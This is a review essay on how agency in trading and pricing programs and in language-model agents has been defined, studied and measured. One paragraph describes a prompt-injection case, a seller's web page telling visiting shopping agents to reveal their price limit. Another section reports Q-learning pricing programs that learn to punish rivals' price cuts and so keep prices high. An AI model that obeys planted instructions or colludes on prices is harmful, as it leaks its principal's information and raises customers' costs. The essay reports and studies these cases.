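They also want simulated agents to have bounded rationality, meaning that they make acceptable rather than perfect choices from incomplete information. Shahidi and colleagues mention that many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. A program that always found the best contract would be an excellent shopping agent but a poor model of those people, and a simulation full of such programs would underestimate what phone companies can earn.

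Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, extend the idea to models of whole economies, which they call economic world models. Their sample program sets up a currency market with 1,000 households, 20 firms and five banks. In each round the agents update their beliefs and act, their actions change what they own, and the market combines the results into new prices, which the agents observe in the next round. Prices must come from these interactions, not from the researcher, because otherwise the model leaves out the feedback it is supposed to study.

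Han and colleagues rank such systems on six levels, from agents with fixed rules up to simulated economies that researchers keep in line with real data. They find that most existing work is on the lower levels. They also require simulated agents to behave like real households and firms. A simulated household could have all four of Wooldridge and Jennings's properties and still spend unrealistically, so researchers have to check its spending against real data. Some features of a market may require much less realistic behaviour, since even traders that bid at random can produce orderly prices.

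## How much agency trading and pricing programs have, from 1993 to the 2020s

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in an experimental market with programs that did almost no reasoning and picked their prices at random, and found that random bidding can produce orderly prices. Later studies looked at programs that learn, react within fractions of a second, or repeatedly meet the same rivals. Together, the studies give some idea of which properties of an agent affect which market outcomes.

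### Random traders and the value of reasoning

Gode and Sunder used a continuous double auction, a version of which runs on most electronic exchanges. Buyers can bid and sellers can make offers at any moment, each new bid or offer has to improve on the best one so far, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an offer meet. Every buyer has a reservation price for each unit and every seller has a cost, and traders know only their own figures.

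Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes how Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of trading program under five patterns of supply and demand. Each market had 12 traders, either all students or all programs. The students had four minutes to trade. The programs took turns at random for 30 seconds and drew whole-number prices between 1 and 200. The unconstrained programs could draw any price in that range, while the constrained ones could not bid above their reservation price or offer below their cost. Neither kind had any memory or used information about the market.

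Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade divided by the largest gain possible. Markets of people and of constrained programs both came close to 99%, while markets of unconstrained programs reached about 90% or less. They concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the rules of the auction, regardless of the traders' intelligence or motives.

A market with two buyers and two sellers shows why this is plausible. The buyers value a unit at 150 and 110, and the sellers' costs are 60 and 120. The total gain is highest, at 90, when the first buyer trades with the first seller and the others don't trade. A constrained program acting for the first buyer bids at random up to 150, while its rival bids only up to 110, so the first buyer usually gets the cheaper unit. If the rival gets it instead, that trade gains 50, and the first buyer can still gain 30 by trading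 with the second seller. The total of 80 is 89% of the maximum. Without the constraint, the second buyer might buy from the second seller, which would reduce the total gain by 10.

The price does not affect these sums, because it only divides the gain between buyer and seller. A market can therefore be efficient while its prices are erratic, and Gjerstad and Shachat show in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that this happened. The typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained random traders, 1.70 with people and 1.74 with programs that used a simple learning rule. Random traders' prices tend to vary less towards the end of a trading period, but they scatter again when the next one begins.

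In 1997 the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that the average price among constrained random traders approaches equilibrium only under certain patterns of supply and demand. Suppose five sellers each have a cost of 100 and three buyers each value a unit at 150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 100, but random traders will trade anywhere between 100 and 150. In a 2011 review, *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, including Cliff, infer that such markets would also be less efficient. That doesn't follow in this example, because buyer and seller together gain 50 from each sale at any price, even though the buyers pay more than the equilibrium price.

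The efficiency result also depends on the auction's rule that each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so the remaining traders drew new prices. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the experiment and finds that its results depend crucially on an assumption of this kind, which earlier researchers had not noticed. A random trader can't calculate how to improve a poor bid, so it needs another chance to bid.

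Gode and Sunder called their constraint a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat object that a budget limits a buyer only to the money in hand, and a buyer may have $200 to spend on something worth $150 to them. An exchange could stop this buyer from bidding $180 only if it knew what the item was worth to them. The constraint is really a rule about the trader's own behaviour, since it rules out any trade that would leave the trader worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise concludes that these traders are more rational than people had believed. In Wooldridge's model, the rule belongs to *action*, not to the environment. The experiment shows that an auction of this kind can be efficient when traders reason very little, but it does not show that an auction can work without any reasoning.

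An owner cares more about their own profit than about the market's total, and even a simple strategy can raise that owner's profit considerably. A program by Todd Kaplan won a trading contest at the Santa Fe Institute, which had a $10,000 prize, against programs that used statistical prediction and machine learning. Kaplan's program waited until the gap between the best bid and the best offer became small, an offer fell below the lowest price of the previous period, or time was running out. It then took the deal if the profit was large enough.

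Kaplan's program depends on other traders to take the initiative. De Luca and colleagues write that when every trader uses it, nobody does anything until the deadline approaches, and then there is a burst of trading without the price settling at equilibrium. A program with almost no pro-activeness can therefore do very well for its owner, as long as most of its rivals are more pro-active.

### Learning programs against people

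Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM were the first to put trading programs and people in the same experimental market, in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (2001). They tested two algorithms that learn from the market. One was ZIP ("zero-intelligence-plus"), which Cliff had designed to fix the failures of random traders. A ZIP seller with a cost of $2.00 and a profit margin of 10% asks $2.20, and it raises or lowers the margin in response to other traders' bids, offers and trades.

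The other algorithm, MGD, uses recent trading to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, and picks the price with the highest expected gain. If a seller's cost is 100, a price of 110 with a 90% chance of acceptance has an expected gain of 9, and a price of 130 with a 40% chance has an expected gain of 12, so MGD would choose 130. This is the economist's rule of maximising expected utility, applied with probabilities the program estimates itself.

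De Luca and colleagues report in their review that IBM's researchers ran six sessions, four with MGD and two with ZIP, each with equal numbers of people and programs. To give people a chance to take part, the researchers made the programs sleep between actions. In the fast version, a program slept for about a second but woke early at any new quote or trade. In the slow version, it slept for about five seconds and woke early only if there was a trade.

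The programs did better than the people in all six sessions. Their average profit was 10,381, 41% more than the people's 7,358. The programs made 102.6% of what they would have earned at the equilibrium price, while the people made 87.6%. The programs could exceed 100% because they bought below that price or sold above it, at the people's expense. Prices also stayed well away from equilibrium, which is odd because prices in this kind of auction usually reach it when the traders are all people or all programs.

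Six sessions are too few to rank the two algorithms, and IBM's researchers never tested MGD in the slow version. De Luca and colleagues searched more than 150 papers that cited the study and found only one replication, which De Luca and Cliff had carried out themselves a decade after the study. The replication confirmed that programs beat people, although Cliff had invented one of the programs.

The programs were both faster and better at calculating than the people, so the 2001 result doesn't show which advantage mattered. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) varied the programs' speed and the structure of the market. With equal numbers of human and ZIP buyers and sellers, the programs again did better. In unbalanced markets, including monopolies and duopolies, fast ZIP programs did worse than both people and slow ZIP programs, which Peng and colleagues call a speed trap. A likely explanation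 is that a program that revises its price after every event concedes quickly to an opponent who can wait, much as the side that concedes faster loses in a negotiation.

People's beliefs about their opponents also affect how efficient a market is. Grossklags and Schmidt ran 18 sessions with a simpler trading program in 2003. When they told the human traders that programs were present, the market became more efficient. When they added programs without telling anyone, the market was less efficient than one with only people. The programs were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the people.

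### Reactivity in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 a program with a simple rule helped to set off a brief collapse in US share prices, known as the Flash Crash. According to the report that the two US market regulators published later that year, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

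The selling program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. It was programmed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. E-mini prices steadied and began to recover, but the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

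The program reacted promptly to its environment, but volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program following a 9% rule would sell about 900 in the next. If those traders start reselling to each other and the volume doubles, the program would sell about 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy.

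The official report found that in 14 seconds shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and it finished the whole sale in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of comparable size, the same company had also taken account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The 1995 definition requires an agent to respond to changes in a timely way but does not specify which changes it should perceive. Here, much of the damage came from having the program track volume but not price or time.

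In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that traded like middlemen, buying and selling all day but never holding much. They classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, and compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price.

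On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when prices rose and sell when they fell. Market makers normally did the opposite, as middlemen usually do. During the crash, only the market makers' pattern changed. Both groups bought as prices began to fall, but neither could absorb a sale of that size. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought, while prices fell further. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

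Quick reactions therefore protected the owners of the fastest programs without steadying the market. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that these traders' sales caused the fall, since prices and holdings affect each other. Their data cover only completed trades and so omit orders that traders placed and then withdrew. They inferred each account's type from its trading, which does not show how the program behind it worked.

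### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

In a futures market with thousands of accounts, a trader rarely deals with the same identifiable rival twice. Shops and petrol stations compete with the same few neighbours every day, which gives them a chance to keep prices high together. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn to do this without exchanging messages. They put two programs in a simulated market, where each received only its own profit and the prices both had charged in the last period. They did not give the programs a model of demand or instruct them to cooperate.

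Each program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with one value for every combination of a situation *s*, here the two most recent prices, and a price *a* that it could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 values. After charging *a* in situation *s*, the program earns a profit π, arrives in a new situation *s′*, and updates one value:

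new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in *s′*]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much the future counts. For example, if the old value is 5, α is 0.15, the profit is 0.3 and the highest value in the new situation is 5.2, the new value is about 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest value. It sometimes tries a random price, but less often over time.

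In the basic version of this market, the programs settled on prices between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made compared with sellers who compete. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to discover undercutting, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. Both then charged low prices for a while before gradually raising them to roughly their earlier level. In most cases, the first program lost more profit as a result than it had gained from its cut.

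This deterrent can be strong. Under the demand formula, two sellers charging the monopoly price each earn about 0.34 a period. A seller that undercuts the other can earn at most about 0.41, for one period. If both then charge fully competitive prices, it earns about 0.22 a period, so it loses more in a single such period than it gained from the price cut.

These programs have no social ability in the 1995 sense, because they send no messages in any language. The stricter sense, getting others with their own goals to cooperate, describes the outcome rather well, but not how the programs reach it. Their tables contain only the consequences of past prices and nothing about what the rival wants, yet that was enough to maintain a pattern that harms customers.

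Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect among German petrol stations, which have to report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no record shows which stations use it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in a station's pricing, such as much faster responses to rivals. Profit margins rose after a station apparently adopted the software, but only if it had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In a 2020 version of the study, the researchers estimated the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted, and found that it began about a year after adoption.

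Margins did not change at stations without competitors, which is good evidence that the software did more than estimate demand better. The delay is what one would expect if the programs had to learn. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted the software and could not inspect it, so they cannot tell whether it learned anything. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that fixed rules can also raise prices if they respond quickly enough. Reactivity alone would be enough if one station's program matched every price cut within minutes, because its neighbour would gain few customers by cutting and have little reason to try.

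Researchers still dispute whether the simulated result carries over to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take centuries at one price change a day. Calvano and colleagues answer that firms can train such programs in simulation before using them. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices are much lower if a program also calculates what it would have earned at the prices it did not charge. A firm needs to know something about demand to build such a program, and it has no obvious incentive to build one that earns less.

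More recent work suggests that prices can be high even without punishment. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, proved that prices close to the monopoly level can arise when neither seller's program contains a threat. This happens when one seller uses a standard type of learning algorithm and the other then chooses its best response. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders in a financial market and found that the traders made excess profits in two ways. In some conditions they learned to punish rivals, and in others they shared a learning bias that made them all trade too cautiously. A test like the forced price cut would detect only the punishment.

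Market experiments with language models have also produced collusion, but Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that many of these experiments involve just two agents and fixed rules for interacting. The same is true of Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, and the fall in profits with three and four sellers suggests that the number of agents matters.

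### Whether fixed-strategy traders are autonomous

Lee and colleagues also deny that ordinary trading programs have any autonomy, whereas under the older definition they have some. In their view, an agent has to be "the primary locus of decision-making", and algorithmic traders are not, because they "rigidly execute pre-programmed strategies". They therefore regard a market full of such programs as a society of the firms that run them, and argue that any pattern in it results from human design choices.

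The selling program of 6 May 2010 easily meets the part of the 1995 definition of autonomy that requires operating without direct intervention. Whether it also controlled its own actions depends on what counts as control. It set the size and timing of its orders, but by a formula it could not change, so anyone who accepts a thermostat as autonomous has to accept this program too.

Lee and colleagues ask for more than this but less than Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy. They allow a user to give the agent its goal but require the agent to work out for itself how to pursue it. Random traders do not do this, and ZIP does it only slightly, by adjusting its margin. The Q-learning programs do it much more, because their designers wrote the learning rule but did not program the punishment.

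One could still call the punishment a consequence of design, since the programs could not have learned it if their designers had not let them remember the last period's prices. In that broad sense, everything a program does follows from human choices, including what language-model agents do. It is more useful to distinguish strategies that people wrote from strategies that programs learned, and the distinction is a matter of degree. Lee and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they propose treating autonomy as an adjustable quantity, measured for example by the range of actions an agent may take.

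The difference matters most to someone trying to find out why a market went wrong. The rule behind the 2010 sale fits in one sentence, and the company could have made it safer by adding a price limit. The rule alone was not enough to predict the crash, which also depended on how other firms' programs would respond. Even a single Q-learning program's behaviour was hard to work out from its 3,375 values, and Calvano and colleagues had to force a price cut to find out what the programs would do.

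## Language-model agents judged by the four properties, from 2023

A large language model continues text, one word or part of a word at a time. By itself it can describe how to buy a laptop but can't buy one. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, which are functions, such as a web search or a payment, that other software carries out when the model outputs a call to them. Interest in such systems grew rapidly in 2023. These agents can attempt far more kinds of task than earlier trading and pricing programs, usually without a strategy written in advance.

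### The loop from percept to action

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant of this kind to buy a laptop for at most $800. The loop runs roughly as follows:

1. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, assembles the model's context: its standing instructions, a list of tools, the customer's request, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes out some reasoning, for instance that it should compare prices before it contacts a seller.
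3. The model writes a tool call in a fixed format, such as a search of one shop for laptops under $800.
4. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context.
5. The model receives the longer context and the cycle repeats, until the model writes a final reply or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The search result is a percept, the written reasoning is reasoning in Hayes-Roth's sense, and the tool call selects an action that the scaffold carries out. In Wooldridge's symbols, the context is the internal state, *next* adds the latest result to it, and the model computes *action*. Wooldridge's *action* always gives the same answer for the same state, whereas a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The context has a maximum length, so on a long job the scaffold has to summarise or drop earlier material.

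Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, divided the same cycle into perception, brain and action. In their example, somebody asks whether it will rain. The perception module turns the question into a form the model can use, the model reasons from the weather outside and internet reports, and the action module answers and hands over an umbrella.

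Xi and colleagues used the four properties from 1995 to argue that language models are suitable brains for agents. As evidence of autonomy, they cited Auto-GPT, a program that can plan and carry out a task given only its description and some tools. They also counted inventing stories as a sign of autonomy, which stretches the 1995 definition. For pro-activeness, they cited models' ability to break a task into parts, but conceded that predicting the next word does not look much like having an intention.

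Most of this evidence is about what a model can do, but the four properties describe a running system. A model that waits for each message in a chat window can keep working for an hour when it runs in a loop with tools. Later studies of whole systems are therefore more informative.

### How long agents work unattended

Some of the most detailed figures are for Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of each turn, which is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model that did the same job in half the time would look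 less autonomous.

People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble.

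The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Jennings and Wooldridge had warned that an agent can ask too often or too rarely, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

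Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or simulated. The figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, so they probably understate how long people let agents work unsupervised today.

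Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made around 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. This division of decisions is close to what Castelfranchi called executive autonomy, and it largely meets the standard of Lee and colleagues, who let the user set the goal as long as the agent works out how to pursue it. The study left out sessions that run without a person, where the agent presumably makes a larger share of the decisions.

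These measurements cover only part of the 1995 definition, which also requires some control over internal state. Language-model agents have weak control of this kind, because each tool result enters the same context as the owner's instructions. An agent can therefore work unattended for an hour and still lack the filter on beliefs and goals that Castelfranchi wanted. For example, a seller could put an instruction on a web page for visiting agents to reveal their price limit, and the model might follow it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, call it hijacking when a third party instructs an agent to pass on confidential information.

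### Changes between one step and the next

An agent in this loop perceives only what the scaffold adds to its context. If a laptop's price drops while the model is writing out its reasoning, the new price can enter the context at the next step at the earliest, and only if a message announces it or the agent searches again.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and a clock that keeps running while the model generates a response. Messages arrive whether or not the agent acts, and the scaffold inserts any waiting notifications just before it calls the model. In one task, the agent has to ask several colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

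GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score, 42%, but completed none of the timed tasks. When the experimenters removed the delay caused by thinking, it completed 34% of them, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8% to 27%. With the delay in place, GPT-5 did slightly better when it reasoned less, scoring 2% at the low setting and 5% at the minimal one. Slowness was clearly a large part of the problem, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the timed tasks without the delay. Some tasks needed several actions almost at once, which a loop that makes one tool call at a time can't manage.

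These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But any model that reasons at length before every action can be delayed in the same way. It resembles Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent, which replanned after each step and did badly when planning was slow. On tasks where the agent had to adapt to new events without such tight deadlines, GPT-5 scored 40%, close to the best result. It could respond sensibly to a change but often not soon enough, and the 1995 definition of reactivity requires both.

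Training contributes to this. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), developers usually train models in environments that do not change while the model reasons. That works well for programming, since code does not normally change while someone thinks about it, but an auction continues while the agent reasons. Tests can have the same limitation. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the platform behind Gaia2, contrasts it with VendingBench, a simulated business in which time advances only when the agent acts and new purchases arrive in a batch each morning. An agent could do well in VendingBench with very little reactivity.

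*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes two ways for an agent to act in a world that changes while it reasons. A reactive agent answers at every step, so it must keep its reasoning short. If the world changes every five seconds and the model writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, it has 500 tokens for each decision. A planning agent thinks for several steps while the world keeps changing, and then follows its plan. Brooks and the planners disagreed over much the same choice in the 1980s, when planning meant search rather than generating tokens.

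### Choosing subgoals and starting work unasked

Language-model agents readily take the initiative once they have a job. An assistant told to buy a laptop for at most $800 may decide by itself to read reviews, and may look at refurbished models if every new one is over budget. In Anthropic's coding sessions, the agent made about 30% of the planning decisions, so users did not choose all the subgoals.

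Starting work that nobody has requested is harder. The basic loop begins with a request and ends with a reply, and then the model stops running until something else, such as a timer or an incoming email, starts it again. Anthropic found agents that checked the health of computer systems at each "heartbeat", a signal that normally comes at regular intervals, and others that monitored email and alerted staff to urgent messages. On a scale from 1 to 10, these uses scored 8.0 and 7.5 for autonomy.

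A timer can start both a payroll program and a monitoring agent, but the payroll program does the same thing every month, while the agent has to judge whether anything needs doing and, if so, what. The agent has some freedom over when to act but much less over its goals, since a person decided that it should keep watch.

Mitchell and colleagues define proactivity as the amount of goal-directed behaviour a system can carry out without a user directly specifying it. This covers both an assistant that chooses where to buy something the customer asked for and one that orders printer ink because it predicts the customer is running low. Customers are likely to see a large difference between the two, since they didn't ask for the ink.

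An agent can also take the initiative without having much autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe one that suggests search terms when it notices its user opening a web browser. It makes these suggestions unprompted but does not act on them until the user approves.

### Natural language and agent protocols

Language models can use ordinary English as their agent-communication language. Xi and colleagues considered this an advantage over artificial languages because people can follow what the agents write to each other.

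Earlier researchers had worked hard on those artificial languages. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* recounts that researchers in a programme that began around 1990 concluded that agents need to agree on a format for stating facts, definitions of the terms, and a standard for messages. KQML and FIPA-ACL supplied the standard for messages. They drew on the philosophy of speech acts, which studies how people use words to do things such as ask or promise. If a seller's agent writes "I can do 700", a buyer's agent has to work out whether this is a binding offer and whether it includes tax. A message labelled as an offer, with an agreed definition of "price", would settle both questions.

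Newer protocols standardise how agents connect more than what their messages mean. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to reach outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in 2025, is meant to let agents from different developers work together. The messages between agents are still mostly free text. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* says this is fine for prototypes but that developers will probably rediscover the need for more structure as systems grow.

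Froger and colleagues tested cooperation by replacing the apps on their simulated phone with agents. The main agent could no longer use these apps directly and had to message the agents in charge of them. With a weaker model in every role, the team completed 8.5% of tasks. Using a stronger model for either the main agent or the app agents raised this to 16–19%, and using it for both raised it to 29%. Giving clear instructions and carrying them out well therefore both seem to matter.

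However, the app agents had no goals of their own, so the test involved no bargaining. It makes the benevolent agent assumption that Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped in 1985. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) criticises current work more generally for optimising agents in isolation and neglecting negotiation and shared norms. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that talks in natural language is social only if it also takes account of roles, norms and expectations. Fluent English is good evidence of social ability in the 1995 sense, but not in the stricter sense of 1999. Only experiments with conflicting interests, such as trade, can test for the stricter sense.

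### Whether anything has changed besides the names

*Agentic AI and Multiagentic: Are We Reinventing the Wheel?* argues that the new vocabulary mostly renames old ideas. It criticises an IBM article that presents "agentic AI" as a framework and "AI agents" as its building blocks. IBM's example is a house where software coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances to save energy. Researchers have called this a multi-agent system for decades. Similarly, a "planner" model that hands parts of a job to "executor" models repeats an older scheme for dividing tasks among agents. Developers who don't recognise the old problem may not look for the old solutions, such as methods for allocating tasks or settling conflicts.

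Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the term "AI agent" still has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording relies on the sense of "agent" as someone who acts for another, while Anthropic's is about who controls the work, without reference to a principal.

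The best argument that language-model agents differ from earlier ones is that they are more general. The Procedural Reasoning System could only combine plans that people had put in its library, and a Kasbah agent could only haggle. A language model can take an instruction that nobody anticipated, divide it into steps and write code to carry them out. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* itself calls this "a leap in capability". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) goes further and calls language-model agents a "fundamental departure", because they combine a general-purpose model with software that lets it act.

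These positions are compatible. The loop fits Wooldridge's 1999 model without much trouble, so the concept of an agent did not have to change. But that model starts from a set A of available actions, which the designers of earlier agents could list. Once one of the tools is "write and run a program", A includes almost anything the computer can do. The old terms still describe such an agent correctly, but its owner learns much less from them about what it might do.

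### Levels and dimensions of agency

The 1995 properties lend themselves to yes-or-no answers, but most language-model agents would have all four to some extent. Several researchers have therefore proposed scales. The idea predates language models, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment, and to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

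Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, at level 4 an approver who deals only with obstacles and important decisions, and at level 5 an observer who can only switch the agent off. They regard the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can be at a low level if its developers make it ask before every action.

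Their proposed test doesn't fully fit this idea. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns the level based on the help it needed. An incompetent agent would fail the early rounds and get a low autonomy level, even if its developers had designed it to run alone.

Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents, rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between two paths. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

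Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without external direction. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and how consequential that environment is, so a slight effect on the physical world scores as high as complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim, through many subgoals that the agent must balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, scores 3 for autonomy but 1 for both efficacy and generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality.

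### One shopping assistant on each scale

Suppose the shopping assistant may search any shop, write to sellers and spend up to $800 without asking. It consults the customer only if it gets stuck or before exceeding the limit, and it stops once it has ordered the laptop.

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (1995) | Yes | It completes the purchase without intervention |
| Reactivity (1995) | Partly | It can notice a new price only between steps, and only if a tool reports it |
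| Pro-activeness (1995) | Partly | It chooses subgoals but waits for the customer's request |
| Social ability (1995) | Yes | It writes to sellers, whether or not it can bargain |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The customer only resolves problems and approves exceptions |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five levels | It decides which tools to use and when, but can't write its own |
| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 4 | It acts alone within the limit, and the customer decides beyond it |
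| Efficacy | 2 or 3 | Its effects are small, but a payment is real |
| Goal complexity | 3 | It divides the purchase into fairly direct subgoals |
| Generality | 2 | It handles only shopping, though the model inside could do more |

Efficacy is the hardest property to score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, physical and "mediated" environments, the last being those where an agent affects the world only through people. An online payment doesn't fit any of these well, because it takes effect without human help but moves no physical object.

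A design change can also alter the assistant's rating on one scale but not the other. If the customer had to approve the payment, the assistant would stay at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since an approver signs off on important actions. It would probably drop to 3 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because it would now rely on the customer for a critical decision.

If the customer were a firm and raised the limit to $80,000 for a hundred laptops, the efficacy score might be the only one to change. The assistant would be no more autonomous, pro-active or sociable, but a mistake could cost a hundred times as much. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate score for how quickly an agent notices change or how it deals with others. An assistant that learned of a price cut an hour late could have the same profile as one that learned of it at once, and one that accepted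 every seller's first offer could have the same profile as one that bargained.

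## Experiments in which language-model agents trade and bargain

A highly autonomous shopping assistant can still buy the wrong laptop, so researchers have begun to put language-model agents into markets and measure what they achieve for the people they represent. One useful test is whether an agent has stable preferences, meaning that it ranks outcomes the same way however the options are presented. Agents in economic theory have stable preferences by definition. When a language-model agent doesn't, it may lack an ability that a newer model will have. But some agents pursue a stable goal competently and still produce bad results for customers. The problem then is the incentives, and a more capable model could make it worse.

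### Single agents and the best possible result

Early tests of economic rationality, such as the 2024 STEER benchmark, examined models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. It is more informative to give an agent a practical job for which experimenters can calculate the best possible result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study mainly of groups, includes several such jobs.

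In one job, four programmers each want a correction merged into a shared program before a deadline, but there isn't enough capacity to test all four corrections. A single agent handling all four requests achieved 92% of the value of the best feasible plan with Claude Opus 5 and 93% with Claude Sonnet 5. It nearly always merged the more valuable of two corrections first.

In a harder task, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their work. In one scenario they wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. A single agent serving everyone reached 64% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. The agents could not see the values that the experimenters had assigned to the jobs, so they had to infer them from what each researcher said about deadlines and consequences. An agent could therefore score low because it misjudged what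 people wanted, even if its choices were consistent with that judgement.

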